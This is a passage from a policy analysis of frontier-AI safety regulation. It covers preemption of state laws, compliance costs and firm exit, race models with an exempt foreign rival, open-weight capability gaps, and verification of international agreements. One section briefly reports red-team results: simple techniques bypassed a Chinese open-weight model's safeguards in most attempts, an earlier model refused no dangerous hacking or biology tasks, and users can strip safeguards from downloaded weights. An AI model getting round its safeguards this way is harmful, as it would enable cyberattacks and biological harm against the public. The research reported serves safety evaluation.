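Opponents of state regulation have tried to remove the existing rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the order as part of the background to New York's law. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, but it cannot repeal them. A federal statute can override state laws, and under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

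Replacing the state laws with a federal minimum safety standard would probably strengthen safety and could close the gap for start-ups with little revenue. Replacing them with federal disclosure rules would simplify compliance for developers but do little about the racing effect. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers would face no mandatory floor designed for catastrophic AI risk unless they also sold in Europe.

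California and New York have tried to make it unnecessary for federal rules to replace theirs completely. California can accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York allows the same but requires a copy of the report. Both arrangements would reduce duplication while keeping the state rules as a fallback.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027 and overrode the state rules immediately, developers would face neither those rules nor most of the federal ones until July 2028, because of the Act's 18-month delay.

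## Compliance costs and the number of firms that remain

A safety floor can drive out some of the firms it governs because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A developer needs much the same safety plan, test results and legal advice whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's income.

For illustration, suppose a floor costs every developer $20 million a year.

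| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Profit before the floor | $1 billion | $16 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 10% |
| Profit after the floor | $980 million | a loss of $4 million |

The small developer closes. Suppose the large one then wins half of the small one's customers, who bring in $100 million in revenue, and keeps 30% of that as profit. It gains $30 million and ends up $10 million better off than before the law. If compliance had cost 1% of revenue instead, the large developer would have paid $100 million and the small one $2 million, and both would have stayed in business.

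A textbook model shows how many firms a market might lose. When *n* equal firms compete on quantity, each earns *S*/(*n* + 1)² before fixed costs, where *S* reflects the size of the market. Firms stay as long as this covers their fixed costs. If a market can support eight firms but not nine, a rise of at most 23% in fixed costs is enough to make one firm leave. For only three to remain, fixed costs would have to rise to between 3.2 and 4 times their original level.

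### New rules and market entry in other industries

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied US cement makers before and after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. The amendments required every plant to have an operating permit, and a company building a new plant also had to pay for extra environmental testing and certification. Industry sources put the cost of that testing and certification at $5 million to $10 million. The government did not finalize limits on the newly regulated pollutants for 12 years, so the cost of making cement barely changed.

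Firms entered local cement markets 15 times in the decade before the amendments, but only four times in the years after. To explain this pattern, Ryan modeled how cement firms enter, expand and leave, and estimated that the average entry cost rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. He then simulated a typical market with two established firms and two possible entrants over 200 periods. Four firms competed in 132 periods at the old entry costs, but in only 78 at the new ones. The higher entry costs also raised prices by about 2% and the largest established firm's profits by 6%. Ryan estimates a total national loss of at least $810 million, not counting the benefits of cleaner air.

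The estimated rise in entry costs is at least four times the direct cost of certification. Delays and legal uncertainty may explain the gap. But anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990 would also appear in the model as a higher entry cost, and Ryan had no unregulated cement industry for comparison. The simulated 40% drop in four-firm periods is also imprecise, with a standard error of 21 percentage points.

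As of 2009, Ryan knew of no firm that had changed how it made cement because of the amendments. Any improvement in air quality up to then would therefore have come from lower output.

Drug regulation also hit small firms harder. Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) estimated the effect of FDA rules on companies of different sizes, using trends in Britain to allow for other causes. Research productivity fell drastically at smaller US companies and only moderately at the largest. The largest companies apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales by more than they lost from lower research productivity.

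The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the use of outside technology suppliers by more than 27,000 websites. Within a week of the law taking effect, the websites had cut their use of them by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, which made the market 17% more concentrated. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues report that the changes had faded overall by the end of 2018 but lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinized most.

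Mobile apps suffered more lasting losses. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the entry of new apps. Many of these apps may have had few users, but the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*. The law also made European apps less intrusive.

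These cases make it likely that a costly floor would reduce entry into AI, but they provide little evidence of how much. App makers and suppliers to websites number in the thousands and are often tiny, so they resemble the firms that build products on top of frontier models more than they resemble frontier developers.

### What compliance costs a frontier developer

Estimated compliance costs for AI are low compared with the cost of building a frontier model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the EU rules then under negotiation. The estimate covers five extra staff for three to five months per model, an outside evaluation and documentation. The total is about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million for one trained with a hundred times as many (10²⁶). That is 1.34% of the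 investment in the smaller model and 0.07% of the investment in the larger one.

The Future Society's investment figure of about €2 billion for the larger model includes buying the chips, which a developer can reuse. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training such a model at about $100 million. The compliance cost is about 1.5% of that training cost.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, but Rinehart, a critic of regulation, arrived at similarly small numbers. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked language models how long a developer would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. The models estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and fewer after that.

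Official estimates are lower still, and industry disputes them. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a US Commerce Department proposal to make developers report on their most advanced models every quarter. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three industry groups objected that this was much too low, and the head of a payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each firm.

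The table converts hours into dollars at $148 an hour, the rate Rinehart gives for a cybersecurity consultant.

| Rule and source of the estimate | Cost | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|
| Strict EU proposal of 2023 (The Future Society) | €1.4 million per model | about 1.5% |
| Early RAISE Act (Rinehart's language models) | $160,000 to $420,000 in the first year | 0.2% to 0.4% |
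| US reporting proposal (Commerce Department) | $49,000 a year | 0.05% |
| US reporting proposal (payments executive) | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | 0.6% to 0.8% |

The burden can be much heavier for smaller AI projects. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 and raise development costs by up to 17%. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistical office expected a "high-risk" system, such as a tool for hiring or credit decisions, to cost about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards. Such costs could reduce the number of firms selling specialized products without affecting the number of frontier developers.

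Training costs are a much bigger obstacle at the frontier than compliance costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. In the textbook model, one year of that growth would be roughly enough to cut the number of firms from eight to three if the market stayed the same size. But the market has also grown quickly, which has probably kept more firms competing.

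But these estimates all cover floors that require little more than documents, reports and some testing. They don't include the cost of fixing the faults that tests find, or of waiting for approval. A start-up that spends $30 million a month and has no other product to sell would spend $90 million during a three-month wait. An established developer might lose more income from the delay, but could fund itself from sales of its existing models. A level floor high enough to neutralize the racing effect could therefore do far more to drive out start-ups than current estimates suggest.

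### Size thresholds

Legislators can protect small firms by exempting them, as California and New York do for most duties, but this also exempts well-funded start-ups that earn little.

An exemption can also discourage growth, because a firm that crosses the threshold takes on the whole cost at once. French labour law, for example, places extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees. Firms cluster just below that size, and those close to the threshold innovate less in response to new demand than other firms do.

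Today's AI laws seem to give developers little reason to stay small. Suppose crossing the $500 million revenue threshold costs a developer $2 million a year, and it keeps 20% of extra revenue as profit. It would then stay below the threshold only if it expected to exceed it by less than $10 million. A fast-growing developer would pass through that range in weeks. But if the floor cost $50 million a year, any developer that expected revenue between $500 million and $750 million would make more profit by staying below the threshold. The stricter the floor, the more a government needs to phase in duties instead of imposing them all at one threshold.

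A developer can evade a threshold based on computing power by staying just under it in initial training and then using more computing power to fine-tune, or adapt, the finished model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes counting fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original computing power. At the American threshold, that much fine-tuning would cost more than $15 million, so the change would not burden small organizations.

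Computing thresholds also cover more firms over time. The Future Society counted two models above the EU's threshold in late 2023, one of them unconfirmed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 30 by April 2025 from the research group Epoch AI. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at that threshold cost tens of millions of euros in 2024. Better chips reduce that cost, so a fixed compliance bill will fall on smaller and smaller projects unless regulators raise the threshold.

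A threshold based on capability would be harder to game, but it could burden followers even more. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that replicating a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could cost single-digit millions in 2026. If replication costs $5 million and compliance costs $1 million, the floor raises the cost of catching up by 20%.

### Do leading developers want rules that keep out rivals?

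Some critics think leading developers support regulation because they already meet the rules they propose, while rivals would have to pay to catch up. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes several versions of this charge. Aidan Gomez of Cohere said the calls for safety looked like a disguised scheme against competition. An analyst quoted by the Associated Press accused the top companies of "creating a wall or a moat within this sector". *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the large US developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, were eroding their commercial lead.

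The laws that have passed resemble what the leading firms were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares six state bills with the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic published to influence legislators. All of them require a published safety plan, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. More demanding proposals mostly failed. Legislators dropped a requirement that firms be able to shut models down, and removed compulsory outside evaluation from the California and New York bills. Illinois's new law is an exception because it makes outside evaluation compulsory.

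This resemblance supports the suspicion that the rules require little of the leading firms. It is weaker evidence that the rules are meant to exclude anyone, since a law that requires little also costs rivals little, and start-ups with low revenue are exempt from most of it. The companies most likely to be hurt would be those too large for the exemption but with little experience of safety work.

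UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* offers another explanation for why firms ask for rules. Bueno de Mesquita, whose model links fragmentation to greater risk, argues that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals by sacrificing safety. A firm can want this for selfish reasons without wanting to exclude anyone. However, his co-author Dziuda also suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving the remaining firms more support. On their model, a firm that sincerely wants a safer race could favour a rule that keeps out rivals, so the two explanations are compatible.

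Capital costs further weaken the charge that compliance costs reduce the number of firms. Mills reports that expensive and scarce chips already filter out most start-ups before compliance matters. A company that can raise $1 billion to train a model can find another $1.5 million for paperwork. Like the cost estimates, this argument holds under current laws but could fail under a long approval process.

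The historical cases show that large firms can profit from regulation, but not that they sought it. Ryan's results imply that the largest cement firms gained from the 1990 amendments, yet their trade association fought the legislation. Regulators may also favour established companies without any improper influence, because they can review a familiar company's work faster.

A good test of a proposed rule is whether it would force the leading AI companies to change what they do, and how many of their rivals could afford to comply. The companies' motives are a worse test, because they are hard to establish and the effect of a floor doesn't depend on them.

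### Fewer rivals or safer ones

When a floor drives firms out, safety may improve only because fewer firms are racing. In that case the number of firms still matters, because the law improved safety by reducing it. In the Armstrong race with *μ* = *e* = 1 and no capabilities known, for example, going from eight developers to three raises the safety level they choose from 0.125 to 0.33.

Suppose the law sets a floor of 0.2 and compliance costs drive five of the eight developers out. Safety then rises to 0.33, compared with 0.2 if all eight had stayed. About 36% of the increase to 0.33 comes from the floor's direct effect on conduct and 64% from the loss of rivals. The three remaining developers are above the floor, so it no longer constrains them, but safety would fall to 0.2 if the other five returned.

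A floor of 0.6 would bind with either number of developers, so losing five of them would add nothing. (If all capabilities are public, fewer firms still help. Under the same floor, the average risk is 0.29 with eight developers and 0.18 with three.)

Under a high floor, firms' exits may add little safety, but they still do harm. Ryan's simulations suggest that consumers lose when a market shrinks from four firms to three. With frontier AI, the public could also lose political power, because the few remaining developers would have more influence over what people can use AI for and over their own regulator, as Boeing had over the FAA.

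A government can keep more firms in the market without lowering the floor. It could run the required tests itself and charge developers in proportion to revenue, which would turn part of the fixed cost into one that grows with the firm. It could also publish ready-made test methods and give small developers earlier test appointments, so that they spend less money while waiting. These measures would cost public money, but probably much less than subsidizing a new competitor to replace one that the law drove out.

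### How data could separate the two effects

A simple statistical model can separate the change in firms' conduct from the change in their number:

safety = *a* + *b·n* + *c·L* + *d·n·L*,

where *n* is the number of firms and *L* is 1 if a floor is in force and 0 otherwise. If extra rivals reduce safety, *b* is negative. A floor that makes every firm safer by the same amount has a positive *c* and leaves *d* at zero. A floor that fully neutralizes the number of firms has a positive *d* that exactly cancels *b*. If the floor works only by removing rivals, *c* and *d* are both zero, and all of the improvement comes through a lower *n*.

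To estimate how a safety floor affects the relation between the number of firms and their safety, researchers need changes in the number of firms that the floor did not cause, such as mergers, lost funding, or subsidized entry by a new developer. If these events changed the other firms' safety before the floor took effect but not afterward, the floor is weakening the relation. Researchers should follow individual firms as well as the industry average, because the average improves whenever a careless firm leaves, even if no other firm changes.

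Researchers can also compare developers just above and just below a size threshold. Both groups face the same rivals, but only those above the threshold must meet the floor, so a gap in safety that opens when the law takes effect is evidence that firms changed their conduct. Timing may also help, because a firm can lengthen its tests as soon as the law takes effect, while bankruptcies and cancelled projects usually take longer.

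There are too few frontier developers for precise estimates, but each releases several models a year. Researchers could compare the days of testing before each release, the number of serious faults that outside testers find, or how quickly developers fix them. To know how careful the firms that disappeared had been, regulators would have to start collecting these figures before a stricter floor takes effect, including from exempt start-ups.

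## Developers outside the jurisdiction

California, New York and the European Union can set safety floors only for developers that operate or sell in their jurisdictions. An exempt rival abroad can keep cutting its precautions, and a regulated firm may then lose the race to it.

### A regulated leader and an exempt rival

Whether a national floor makes the race safer depends on how far ahead the regulated firm is. This section extends the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, using two teams that know each other's capabilities. Enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1), so a rival's success is worth nothing to a team. The law requires the leader to choose a safety level of at least *m* = 0.6, while the rival may choose any level. As in the original model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level.

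Without a floor, the leader wins at a safety level equal to its lead, Δ. With the national floor, the result depends on the lead:

- With a lead of 0.1, complying costs the leader more than its whole lead. The rival wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.5, which is the floor minus the lead. If it chose a higher level, the leader could legally retake first place. The winner's safety rises from 0.1 to 0.5.
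- With a lead of 0.4, the rival has to cut its safety to 0.2 to win. It does so, because losing would be worth nothing to it. The winner's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2.
- With a lead of 0.7, the leader chooses 0.7, as it would without a law. Even a rival that drops every precaution cannot catch it, so the floor changes nothing.

| Lead | Winner's safety with no floor | Floor on the leader only | Floor on both teams |
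|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 (rival wins) | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 (rival wins) | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The exempt rival wins whenever the regulated team's lead, Δ, is smaller than the floor, *m*, and the rival's safety is then *m* − Δ. A floor of 0.6 therefore helps if the lead is below 0.3, does harm if it is between 0.3 and 0.6, and has no effect above that. If capabilities are random between 0 and 1 and the regulated team is ahead, the average risk of disaster is 0.67 with no floor, 0.59 with the national floor and 0.14 with a floor on both teams, so exempting the rival loses most of the benefit. If the exempt team is ahead instead, the national floor works as well as a worldwide one, because a floor only has to stop the runner-up from undercutting the leader.

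The leader's government may not care much that the winner is safer. At a lead of 0.1, the floor raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 10% to 50%, but the foreign firm wins. Suppose the government values its own firm's success at 1 and a foreign firm's success at 1 − *E*. The floor is then worthwhile only if 0.5(1 − *E*) is more than 0.1, so *E* must be below 0.8.

Competition policy can also change the lead. Suppose a break-up divides the leader's computing power and cuts its lead over the foreign rival from 0.7 to 0.5. With the floor in force, the winner's safety drops from 0.7 to 0.1. The floor stops the new domestic firms from undercutting each other on safety, but the foreign rival can now undercut all of them.

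### How long the lead is

The best public evidence compares closed models, most of them American, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and counts the days since a public closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

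Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026. For hacking ability, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* found in October that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had stayed about the same.

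All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the gap between unreleased models could be smaller or larger than the public one.

Converting these gaps into leads in the race model requires knowing how much time full precautions take, because a lead of 1 equals the time a team saves by dropping all of them. If full precautions took 12 months, a three-month lead would be 0.25. The exempt rival would win with a safety level of 0.35, slightly safer than the 0.25 the leader would have chosen without a floor. If full precautions took six months, the same lead would be 0.5, and the rival would win with a safety level of 0.1. If full precautions took 12 months and the gap were six and a half months, the lead would be 0.54 and the winner would have almost no safety. Nobody has measured how long full precautions would take,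 so the gap in months is not enough to determine whether a national floor would help.

A leader that stops may have more time than its lead suggests. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to absorb. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment, then

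catch-up time / original lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

At *u* = 3.9, where diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, this ratio is 2, so a leader that is six months ahead could halt for a year before losing its lead. A follower that relies entirely on its own research would catch up with the halted leader in six months.

Gan takes the six months and the year from a forecasting scenario and infers the diffusion share from them, so none of these figures is evidence about China. Data on chips do suggest that China has less capacity to do its own research. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

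### Models that anyone can download

Release rules rely on developers controlling access to their models. The developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and run private copies. Publishing the weights in one country makes the model available everywhere, and although a regulator can order the company to take down its own copy, the company cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

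The safeguards on recent Chinese models were weak to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the safety nonprofit SaferAI had similar results with the earlier GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

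A law can still reach the companies that host open-weight models from developers outside the jurisdiction. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other organizations run the model on their own machines. Rules for hosting companies would cover much of this commercial use, but not a criminal with enough hardware to run the model.

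A model released abroad can also lower a domestic safety floor. The security duty in the EU's Code of Practice exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, so each stronger open-weight release from abroad exempts more European and American models.

Openness has benefits too. AISI points to private hosting, adaptation to special tasks and some kinds of safety research. Openness might also slow the race. In Gan's model of racing labs, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. But real releases come late, and labs keep much of their research private, so the model gives only a weak reason to expect today's open-weight models to ease competition.

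### Reaching firms abroad

Regulators in older industries influence foreign firms by controlling access to the domestic market. Since 1992 the FAA has audited other countries' aviation authorities to see whether they enforce international safety standards. If an authority fails, the country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones, and US airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico lost its passing rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. These restrictions give a country with a large tourist trade good reason to improve its oversight, and the FAA doesn't have to examine every airline itself.

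Since 2006 the European Union has published a list of airlines that are not allowed to fly there, which can include every airline that a particular country certifies. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and cleared the last of them in 2018. The banned airlines could still fly within Indonesia, where most of their passengers were, so the ban could protect those passengers only by putting pressure on the Indonesian authorities.

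The FDA inspects foreign drug factories and can issue an import alert, which lets officials hold a product at the border without testing it. By the agency's count in 2025, it makes about 3,000 inspections abroad each year and 12,000 at home, and foreign factories have often had weeks of notice. In 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, was linked to dozens of deaths in the United States. The ingredient came from a Chinese plant that the FDA had never inspected because it had confused the plant with one that had a similar name. The agency has also exempted some drugs from import alerts to avoid shortages. An AI regulator might likewise hesitate to exclude a foreign model that many businesses depended on.

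These tools work because an aircraft has to land and a shipment has to pass through a port. The EU's AI Act applies the same principle to AI models, which are much harder to stop. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative there. A fine or a ban is a serious threat to a developer with European customers, but not to one that publishes its weights and earns nothing in Europe. When Italy's data protection authority acted against China's DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model.

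EU rules can also change what companies sell elsewhere, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. This is most likely when it is impractical for a company to make a separate version for the EU. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if it tests the model and protects it against theft to satisfy the EU, users in other countries benefit too.

Companies can also keep products out of Europe. In 2024, Meta excluded companies and individuals based in the EU from its licence for Llama models that handle images. The Code's duties resemble what the leading American firms were already doing, so their behaviour elsewhere is not clear evidence of EU influence. Such influence is plausible for American developers with large European sales but probably weak for Chinese open-weight developers. It does not extend to military or government projects that never enter the market.

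### China's own rules

Chinese developers have binding rules of their own. The Interim Measures of 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to file their algorithms with the authorities, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated content.

A Chinese technical standard that supports these assessments sets a numerical safety floor. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

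The Chinese tests mainly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal research or foreigners who download a model. A separate government framework discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is not binding. These gaps may explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks despite coming from a heavily regulated market. A Chinese developer is close to an exempt rival on the catastrophic risks that American and European laws address, though it still has to spend time on other kinds of precautions.

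China has also loosened its rules with competition in mind. Abiri notes that the final Interim Measures dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. He cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's leniency may give its firms a short-term advantage.

### Whether domestic floors hand the race to rivals

Many American politicians argue that strict rules at home would let China win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style regulation. On this view, a delay is dangerous even if it makes American models safer, because the country that gets the most powerful AI first could use it against the others or set the rules for everyone.

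Gan's simulations give this argument some support. When a leader and a foreign follower both race, the probability that either causes a catastrophe is 80%. A domestic ceiling on monthly risk reduces the danger from the leader's own models but raises the worldwide probability to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most when its models are most capable, which lets the unregulated follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

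Under a different domestic rule, where the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the worldwide probability falls instead, to 41%. The scenario is illustrative, but it suggests that the design of a national floor matters a great deal when a rival is exempt.

Abiri replies that the case for deregulation holds only if a lead gained by speed lasts, safety rules slow developers significantly, and arriving first adds more security than haste removes. He doubts all three. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. If rivals catch up within months, a country that gives up safety for speed soon loses its lead, but the danger remains. A system that its developer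 cannot control would threaten both countries, whichever built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that haste also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

Because leads are short, moving faster gains a country little, but even a modest delay could lose it first place. Around 2023, Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* argued for regulation from the opposite premise, that the United States was far enough ahead of China to adopt safety rules without losing its lead. In the race model, a national floor is harmless when the lead is long and makes the winner safer when the lead is very short, so the arguments from long and short leads can each be right about their own case. Both overlook intermediate leads, where the floor lets a rival win that has to be reckless to do so.

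How much the law slows developers therefore matters a great deal. The current American laws cost a frontier developer very little and don't require it to wait for approval, so they are unlikely to change who wins. The objection is stronger against a test that would delay models by many months. To impose such a test, a government would need either a longer lead than the public figures suggest or some way to bind its closest foreign rival.

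### What an agreement would have to verify

One way to bind a rival is mutual recognition, in which each country enforces its own floor and accepts the other's approvals. Aviation authorities do this for aircraft designs. Other countries relied heavily on the FAA's approval before the 737 MAX crashes, but afterwards the European regulator did its own review before it let the aircraft fly again. Countries that recognized each other's AI tests would have to check both the foreign rules and the assessor, including who appoints it, whether it can fail a national champion, and whether the model in use is the one it tested. They would also have to agree on which dangers to test for, since China's tests and the EU's currently cover different ones.

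A treaty could limit development itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement that would cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors could classify the training data and run the tests. The tests are the weak point because they can show that a model has an ability, but nobody can yet prove that it lacks one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also lists open technical problems in how countries could show each other that their AI systems comply.

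Inspectors could deter violations without catching every one. In an example from Gan, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The time available for detection shrinks during a pause because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but one that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months. Inspections must therefore become more frequent, and in Gan's example they cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause,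 and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. The payoffs and costs are invented, but the decline in detection time follows from the growth in computing power.

The withdrawal terms would need the same attention. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 START nuclear treaty perhaps the closest precedent. START let a country leave with six months' notice. After two years of Gan's pause, a follower that resumed work in secret on the day it gave notice would catch up before the notice expired. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips and audit data centres throughout the agreement, even if neither country appeared to have trained a better model.
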